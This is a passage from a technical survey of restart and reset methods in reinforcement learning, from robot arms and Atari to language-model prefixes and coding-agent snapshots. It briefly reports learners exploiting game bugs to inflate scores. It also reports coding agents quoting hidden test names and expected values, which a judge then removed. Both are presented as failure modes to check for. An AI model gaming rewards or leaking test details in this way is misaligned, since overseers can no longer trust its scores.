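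Several methods from 2026 choose restart states based on how often the current policy succeeds from them. If the policy always succeeds or always fails from a state, another run from there provides little to learn from. When a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 but about 0.1 for p = 0.01. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) favours states from which outcomes vary widely. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) adapts a robot's starting positions to its recorded success on each part of the task. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) aims for an adjustable success rate, but gives every starting configuration some chance of selection.

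Before the first success, a promising state and a dead end rank the same in these rankings, because p is 0 for both. Novelty or uncertainty is therefore the better guide until some runs earn a reward and success rates become useful.

### OmniReset: generating starting states for a robot arm

In robotics, a program often generates the starting states, which is a form of μ-resets. OmniReset, which Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, applies it to tasks where an arm has to move one object to a goal. The user specifies the object, the goal and the workspace, and the program generates four kinds of state:

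- **Reaching.** The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- **Near the object.** The gripper is close to one of 1,000 computed grasp points, either open or closed.
- **Grasped.** The gripper holds the object in the air.
- **Near the goal.** The program puts the object at the goal, dislodges it with small random forces and places the gripper against it.

The program discards states in which objects overlap or fail to settle after a few simulator steps. PPO then starts each episode from a stored state chosen at random, without ranking them. The policies learn to finish from near the goal before they succeed from farther away, even though the method doesn't impose this order as PSDP and the backward algorithm do.

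The tasks included inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg, fitting a drawer, stacking cubes and sliding a block up a wall. In simulation, policies that started from the reaching states succeeded about 95% of the time with the peg, 94% with the leg and 90% with the drawer. Three other methods, each using 100 successful demonstrations, made some progress when the object's starting position hardly varied but struggled when it varied widely.

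One of these methods imitated the demonstrations, another earned extra reward for following them, and the third restarted from states along them. The third is the fairest comparison for the generated states because it also used PPO. However, it chose its starting states by success rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generated states' variety. An experiment within OmniReset tests that effect more directly. When the program generated a narrower range of grasps, learning was slower and the success rate was lower.

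How the program generates states also matters. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) compares several methods. Random placement performed poorly on a task with a sphere, presumably because it rarely produces states where the robot's limbs hold the sphere still. Sampling states that satisfy such physical constraints worked better.

To control a real robot arm, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues recorded 80,000 simulated runs and trained a second policy to imitate them from camera images. That policy ran on the arm without further training.

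| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera policy, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Real attempts | 41 | 55 | 52 |

A policy trained only on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time. The real-robot figures count an attempt as a success if the robot finished without human help, no matter how many times it retried. The robot inserted the peg on the first try in only 22% of attempts. It often had to recover from its own mistakes, so it benefited from having practised from awkward positions.

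### Other comparisons at equal numbers of steps

In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) ran PPO with and without resets on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Both versions ran for 4 million steps. During the first half, the version with resets occasionally started an episode from a random state near the goal. It ended with the better policy, even though it had no resets in the second half.

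The starting positions ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. In the standard version of the task, the goal is at 0.5 and the track ends at 0.6, so half of these positions were at or beyond the goal. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing where the goal is. A learner that can only return to states it has visited may gain less.

Changing when episodes begin can help even without saved states. Robot learning systems often run thousands of simulator copies at once and update the policy every few steps. If all copies start together, each update uses data from only one part of the episode, such as the opening or the ending. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) advanced each copy by a different number of steps before training.

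On a cube-stacking task with 100-step episodes, staggering raised the final reward from 0.62 to 0.74 after 100 million steps when the policy updated every 8 steps. With updates every 32 steps, the reward was 0.75 with staggering and 0.79 without. Staggering also made little difference on a humanoid walking task, where random falls already put the copies at different points in their episodes.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that sending the learner back to the true start early can also speed up learning on small tasks, including MountainCar. Such a reset shortens the path to the goal if the learner has wandered away, but lengthens it if the learner was getting closer. Restarting from saved states changes the mix of steps in each update and the length of runs, so comparing it with an untuned online baseline can overstate its benefit.

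### Costs and signs of failure

Saving simulator states takes memory and time. On Atari, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues saved every tenth state and kept up to a million. At 10 kilobytes each, a million saved states would fill 10 gigabytes.

**Incomplete saves.** An Atari learner usually receives the last four frames together, so a save has to include those frames as well as the game's memory. Otherwise, the first observations after a reload mix frames from two different moments. To detect missing information, the user can load the same save twice and play the same actions with the same random seed. Any difference in observations or rewards means the save is incomplete. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) explains that a reset with the wrong hidden state can produce correct next observations but wrong later ones, so the test should run for many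 steps.

**A policy that is good only from saved states.** As with μ-resets, the user should track success from saved states and from the true start separately. In the UFLP experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the highest score during data collection was 14,300, while the final policies averaged 6,235. A learner can reach such a high score over several restarts without being able to repeat the whole route. Starting more episodes from the true start may help, as may the backward algorithm.

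**The policy may be unable to reach some saved states**, mainly generated ones. A sign of this is that success from those states keeps improving while runs from the true start never come near them. Restarting from them wastes experience and can also teach the learner the wrong action, as in the two-step game where PSDP fails.

An archive that keeps the best run to each state favors lucky runs. Suppose a route requires ten jumps, each of which succeeds one time in ten whatever the player does. A learner that can save after each jump finishes the route in about 100 tries, but a policy that starts from the beginning succeeds once in 10 billion runs. To check for lucky routes, the user can replay the stored actions many times with new random seeds. If the average score is far below the stored one, the route may depend on luck. Some routes fail this test only because they need small corrections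 along the way, which a policy can learn to make. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest exploring with a policy in the random environment itself, so that the learner discovers unrepeatable routes early.

Restarts help a learner find good strategies, but they also help it find bugs that raise its score. Go-Explore found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the "treasure room curse", and Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues suspect that the same bug produced some scores above 100,000. A sudden jump in score is therefore a reason to watch the run and check for a bug.

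In robotics, the sign is a large drop in success rate on the real machine, such as the fall from 84% to 15% with the drawer. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues found that some policies turned the peg around by dropping and catching it, which worked in simulation but was unreliable on the real arm. So they trained several policies, tested each in simulation with random noise added to its actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise was a good predictor of success on the robot.

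### A test plan

Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish solving a simulator from using it as a stand-in for learning in the real world. Restarts are legitimate when the goal is to solve the simulator, but they make the experiment misleading when the simulator is a stand-in, because a real environment cannot be reloaded. The following plan is for someone who wants a good final policy and does not mind how much reward the learner loses during training.

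1. Test the saves as described above. Then reload with new random seeds and check that the outcomes vary, unless the simulator is meant to be deterministic.
2. Train three versions: online, with restarts from random saved states, and with restarts from ranked ones. Use the same network, the same number of updates per transition and equal effort on tuning. Give the online version staggered starts and a well-chosen time limit.
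3. Give each version the same total number of transitions. Include repeated draws, the steps used to generate starting states and any later training without saves.
4. At regular intervals, freeze each policy and test it from the true start without saves, with the randomness it will face in use. Test the best checkpoint again on new episodes, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.
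5. Use at least ten seeds if possible. Compare how many transitions each version needs to reach a useful score, and record the running time.

The comparison here also depends on whether experience is counted in runs or steps. If full episodes last 1,000 steps, p_init is 0.2 and restart points are spread evenly over the episode, the average run lasts 0.2 · 1,000 + 0.8 · 500 = 600 steps. Comparing learners at equal numbers of runs would therefore give the restarting learner 40% less experience.

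If random restarts do as well as ranked ones, the ranking is not worth its extra complexity. If neither beats the online version and rewards are frequent, saving states is probably unnecessary. If rewards are rare and all three versions score zero, a longer run may be worthwhile, provided the restarting learners reached parts of the environment that the online learner did not. Otherwise, the measure of novelty or uncertainty probably needs to change first.

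## Restarting language models from partial solutions

While a language model is writing an answer, its state is the text of the prompt and the tokens generated so far. To return to an earlier point, a program deletes everything after it and sends the remaining text to the model again. This requires no separate save and reload functions, and the model generates each continuation with new random draws. *VinePPO* (2024) bases a training method on these restarts, which, according to the paper, avoid most of the overhead that restarts have in other environments.

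Adding a token to a text always gives the same result, so a learner that can supply its own tokens can rebuild any prefix. The model also processes a supplied prefix far faster than it could generate it. The learner loses this advantage if the interface accepts only a question and returns a complete answer.

Restarting a language model from a partial solution restores the text exactly, but feeding that text in again may not reproduce the model's original internal calculations. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns of this difference and advises measuring how much repeated runs vary.

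Language model training uses restarts in three ways:

| Purpose | Where runs start | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one step of an answer | Just before and just after the step | Local simulator |
| Practising from the model's own partial answers | Random points in its answers | Local simulator |
| Practising from correct solutions | Points in solutions that someone supplies | μ-resets, or hybrid resets if the learner also branches from its own answers |

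If the correct solutions came from the model itself, their prefixes are states it has already visited, and local simulator access is enough.

### Judging a single step

A maths answer usually earns a reward only at the end, so the learner has to work out which steps deserved credit. PPO trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial answer. In the *VinePPO* experiments, that network ranked candidate steps barely better than chance.

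VinePPO replaces the learned value network with rollouts, much like the vine method for robots. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the credit for a step as the average reward of K continuations started after the step minus the average reward of K continuations started before it. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the credit is 0.5.

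With eight continuations, each average has a standard error of up to 0.18, so a single judgement is unreliable, although the errors partly cancel over many steps. An answer with 20 steps needs 160 extra continuations. Even so, VinePPO beat PPO on two standard sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. It can't help with a problem the model never solves, because all the averages are then zero.

### Starting from the model's own prefixes

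Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, cut off incorrect answers at various points and let the model continue. For most of these answers, continuing from just the first 20% was already much less likely to succeed than starting over. Models rarely recovered from a bad beginning, even when they wrote far more text.

Their training method teaches a model to give up on such beginnings. It cuts several of the model's answers at random points, up to 80% of the way through, and samples several continuations from each. A continuation earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an intermediate reward for choosing to start over. That reward is the estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch:

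P(correct) · (1 − P(restart)^R) / (1 − P(restart)),

where R is the number of restarts allowed, and the probabilities come from continuations of the other prefixes. If 40% of those are correct, 20% choose to restart and R is 2, the reward is 0.4 · 0.96/0.8 = 0.48. Starting over then pays off whenever the current attempt has less than a 48% chance of success.

Training raised the rate at which the model starts over, from 0.5% of answers to over 30%. With the same number of generated tokens, the method gave better results than DAPO, a recent method that always starts from the question alone. The trained model has learned to start over without a program to restart it.

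### Starting from correct solutions

DAPO is one of several methods based on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which sample several answers to each question and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. Like other policy-gradient methods, they learn nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong. Starting the model from a prefix of a correct solution can raise its success rate on such a question above zero.

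An early version of this idea used human preferences instead of correct answers. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang and Zhan (2024) started runs from partial responses in a dataset of human comparisons. They proved that the trained policy does at least as well as any policy the dataset covers. On summaries and on a set of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 rated the trained policy's output above that of PPO and of DPO, which learns directly from the human comparisons.

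**AdaBack.** Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust how much of the solution the model receives for each problem:

1. Start with a range from 0 to 1 for the share of the solution to reveal.
2. Draw a share from the range, reveal that much and sample several completions.
3. If the average reward is below a threshold, make this share the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the upper limit and reset the lower limit to 0.
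4. Repeat the next time the problem comes up. Occasionally reveal nothing, so that the model also practises on the bare question.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 2 of 8 completions succeed when the model receives 60% of the solution. The next share it receives will be between 60% and 100%. If 6 of 8 succeed at 80%, the next share will be between 0% and 80%.

The first test of this method used an artificial task with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its choice and then a check bit, which depends on the chosen bit, the input bit and the previous check bit. Random guessing gets all the check bits right once in 65,536 attempts, but half the time if the model is given everything except the last pair. With 1,024 training examples, a small Llama model learned the task in under 700 iterations. When the same model was instead trained to imitate the solutions and then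 trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, it never got beyond partial credit for correct formatting. R3, an older method that mixes prefixes of all lengths from the start, reached an average reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The gains on maths problems were smaller. The table gives test accuracy in percent for models with 1 or 3 billion weights. Each "Paired GSM8K" problem combines two GSM8K problems.

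| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 3B | DeepScaleR, 3B | Paired GSM8K, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9 | 63.7 | 15.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 72.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack only | 39.2 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 10.6 | 49.2 |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 19.9 | 12.5 | 42.2 |

The second row is the fair baseline, because it uses the same solutions as AdaBack. AdaBack alone beats it by 0.6 to 6.5 points in these columns. Amani and colleagues trained every baseline until it stopped improving, so the table compares final accuracy rather than how much training each method needed. R3 did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, where solutions divide neatly into lines, and worse on DeepScaleR, the hardest set. AdaBack did not help models that could already solve nearly all the training problems.

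**PrefixRL.** Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, counted the cost of finding the solutions as well. They chose 1,000 maths problems that a Llama model with 8 billion weights had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Sample answers from the model until one is correct for each problem.
2. Cut each correct answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
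3. Train on the resulting 3,000 problems with a prefix and the 1,000 original problems together. Update the model only on tokens it generates itself, never on the prefix.

A model with N weights uses an estimated 2N arithmetic operations for each token it samples and 6N for each token used in an update. Sampling an answer and training on it therefore takes four times as much computation as sampling alone. If a correct answer takes 1,000 attempts to find, the search uses as much computation as sampling and training on 250 answers of the same length.

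Counting the computation spent on the search, PrefixRL needed about half as much as the strongest baseline, which trained the model to imitate the correct answers before reinforcement learning. When the training problems were posed without a prefix, PrefixRL's final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The gains carried over to new problems. Llama's success rate with one attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on the AIME 2025 competition and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

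### From long prefixes to the bare question

When the model trained only on problems with prefixes, its accuracy rose first on problems with prefixes of similar length, then on those with shorter prefixes, and eventually on problems with no prefix. Setlur and colleagues call this *back-generalization*. The transfer was much slower when the model trained only on very long prefixes, but it was still measurable after 800 steps.

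If a learner stores a separate entry for each state, experience late in a solution doesn't change its first moves. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on later steps can also change how it starts. On one problem, about 90% of the model's continuations initially used a theorem that appeared in many of the prefixes. During training this share fell, and a different approach became more common, having initially appeared in under 2% of answers. The same shift occurred when the model was given the question without a prefix, so it was not simply copying the prefixes.

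How much a model learns from another model's prefixes depends on how well they suit it. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's solutions as from its own, but Llama's solutions helped Qwen less. Llama also needed more attempts to find its solutions.

Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for their mixture of problems is also best for the original problems, assuming that every solution is correct and that one policy in the class can reproduce them all. They also construct a task on which starting from prefixes needs exponentially fewer training samples than starting from the beginning. If each solution took up to R attempts to find, the relevant term in their bound grows only with log R. A search of a billion attempts adds about 21 to that term, but someone still has to run those attempts. The exponential saving is therefore available only to a learner that already has the solutions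 or can find them with little computation.

### An exponential gap from access alone

A similar gap exists even if nobody supplies a solution. Rege proves this for *KL-regularized* post-training, in which the model tries to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(new model ‖ base model).

The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The proof reuses the hidden path of tokens from earlier. The correct answer to one hard prompt has a known opening of D tokens, a hidden middle of L tokens and one of two possible last tokens. The opening and middle form the path, and only the complete correct answer earns a reward.

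In an example with 10 possible tokens, a probability of 0.5 for the correct one, D = 30 and L = 10, a learner that can return to prefixes first builds up the opening, then samples the next token 76 times at each of the 10 hidden positions. It finds the exact best policy with probability at least 95%, using at most 801 queries and one graded answer.

A learner that must start every rollout from the prompt makes progress only when the model gets through the opening by itself, which happens once in 2^30 (about a billion) rollouts. With only a few graded answers, this learner needs at least about 716 million rollouts to come within β/4 of the best policy with probability 2/3. The reward, the penalty and the set of allowed policies are the same as for a learner that can restart from partial solutions.

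Once a learner can choose the prefix, it also matters what the interface returns. On the hidden path, the most likely next token is enough. Rege gives another example in which that token is useless. The informative prefixes form a tree with two branches at each point. One branch follows the most likely token, which is the same at every prefix. The other follows a different token, which has twice the probability of each remaining one. If the interface returns only the most likely token, the learner cannot find the second branch.

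An interface that returns logits, which are scores for all possible next tokens, reveals the branch in one query. With 10 possible tokens and a tree of depth 5, which has 31 branching points, 31 logit queries are enough. Drawing tokens instead takes about 4,300 draws at each point, or 133,000 in all, for 95% confidence. The number of branching points roughly doubles with each level, so neither method can recover a deep tree in full.

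### How well the base model covers good answers

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) keep access fixed and ask how good the base model has to be. They measure this with the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. A high value means the base model rarely produces some of the answers the best policy favours.

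They count graded answers and samples from the model separately. Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of graded answers. But if the learner can only sample whole answers and grades a small fraction of the possible ones, the number of samples must, in the worst case, grow with the smaller of the coverage coefficient and an exponential in 1/β. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both counts polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the other quantities. It grades an answer only if the answer's features differ enough from those of answers already graded, much as new pairs are added to a core set.

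With local simulator access, a second algorithm depends on coverage of each token rather than the whole answer. It saves informative prefixes and learns backwards from the last token. If the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token at each of 30 steps, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 per token but about a billion for the whole answer. In the example from Rege, the ratio is at most 10 for any token and about 9 trillion for the whole answer.

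This second guarantee also requires the best policy to adjust the base model's next-token probabilities through a linear function of known features. The penalty β then limits how errors spread to earlier steps, much as the suboptimality gap does for a linear Q\*. Foster and colleagues compare their setup to a network in which only the last layer can change.

Both sets of results leave out much of what happens in practice. In the hidden-path problem, one wrong token ends all guidance, but a real model can notice a mistake and correct it, though the experiments with incorrect answers suggest that it rarely does. A maths problem also has many acceptable solutions, in different wordings, so a model doesn't have to produce one exact sequence. Neither theory accounts for back-generalization. The exponential gaps are therefore a reason to try restarts on long problems with rare rewards, but they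 don't predict how much a particular model will gain.

### Agents that change files and websites

For a model that uses tools, the text is only part of the state. Suppose a coding agent damages a file at turn 20. If a program resets only the conversation to turn 15, the agent continues from text in which the file is intact, but the file on disk is still damaged. The program also has to restore the disk to its state at turn 15.

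In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to give coding agents local simulator access. Each attempt runs in a small virtual machine. After every turn, the system saves the matching conversation and only the parts of the disk that changed. The resources needed for a save therefore depend on how much the agent wrote. The agent is not allowed to leave programs running between turns, so the system never has to save the machine's memory.

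Tasks that involve running programs need more complete saves. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that the usual way of copying a Docker container, a common kind of isolated environment, loses everything in memory. Its system copies running processes, files, network state and memory together, and duplicates data only when a branch changes it. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and reloads in milliseconds, and does the saving while the agent waits for the model's next reply.

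For agents that use a browser, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that include the browser's memory. The system closes open network connections when it reloads a snapshot, and its checks cannot guarantee identical behaviour when outside services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) also saves remote environments that its system controls. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo changes to outside services, such as sending an email, so training tasks need a stand-in for any outside service the agent can change.

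### What branching saves for coding agents

When an attempt fails, SPROUT gives the same model the output of the hidden tests and asks it to choose a saved turn and write a better next action. The agent then continues from that action without further help. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% in one attempt. Four independent attempts solved 68.1% and used 1,409 million tokens, while SPROUT solved 85.8% with 652 million.

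Most of this gain came from the feedback. When the agent returned to the chosen turn but received no new action, it solved only 49.6% of the tasks, using about 600 million tokens in total. In a related experiment with the same model, the first attempts alone had solved 46.0%. An agent that returns to an earlier turn with the same plan in its conversation may well make the same mistake again. Hiding the test output and revealing only whether the attempt passed reduced the share of tasks solved to 53.1%.

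Learning from one failure before trying again also helped. With up to eight branches per task, running them all in one round solved 76.1% of the tasks. Running them one at a time, with a new review after each, solved 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens. However, these rounds have to run in sequence, which limits how much work can run in parallel.

Liu and colleagues then used branching to train Qwen3.8-27B. Each group contained two complete attempts and three branches from each, while the GRPO baseline used eight complete attempts.

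| | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | – | 3.77 hours | 2.28 hours |

These scores are better evidence of learning than the earlier ones because the trained model worked without test output or saved turns. However, GRPO and SPROUT differ by only five tasks on the first benchmark, and GRPO was a weak baseline on the other two, where it made the model worse. SPROUT's training also used the test output when both complete attempts failed, while GRPO used only the final result, so the comparison doesn't show how much restarts alone would contribute.

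### Checking that the gain is real

A comparison at equal tokens should count those spent on the search for solutions, abandoned branches, continuations used only to judge a step, and any calls that review failures. If one method samples more and another trains more, arithmetic operations are a fairer measure than tokens. For agents, the comparison should also include the time spent saving and restoring environments.

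A prefix that covers 80% of a solution may already contain the answer. To check, the user can make the model answer immediately after the prefix, without further reasoning. If the model scores almost as well as it does with full reasoning, the prefix reveals too much. The baseline should have access to the same solutions, and none of those solutions should be for test problems.

Feedback can leak in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that when they passed advice to the agent as a message, it often quoted the names of hidden tests or their expected values. They instead had the model write the next action in its own voice, and during training a judge removed actions that mentioned hidden tests. Comparing against a run with only pass or fail as feedback shows how much of the gain depends on the test output.

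The final test should measure success from the bare prompt, with no prefix or hints and, for an agent, a fresh environment. During training, measuring success at several prefix lengths, including zero, helps show where the model needs practice. If success rises when the prefix covers 60% of the solution but stays flat at shorter lengths, the model probably needs practice with shorter prefixes. Detecting rare successes takes many attempts, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will usually show no successes in eight. More attempts do not make up for a small set of problems. AIME 2025 has only 30, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.
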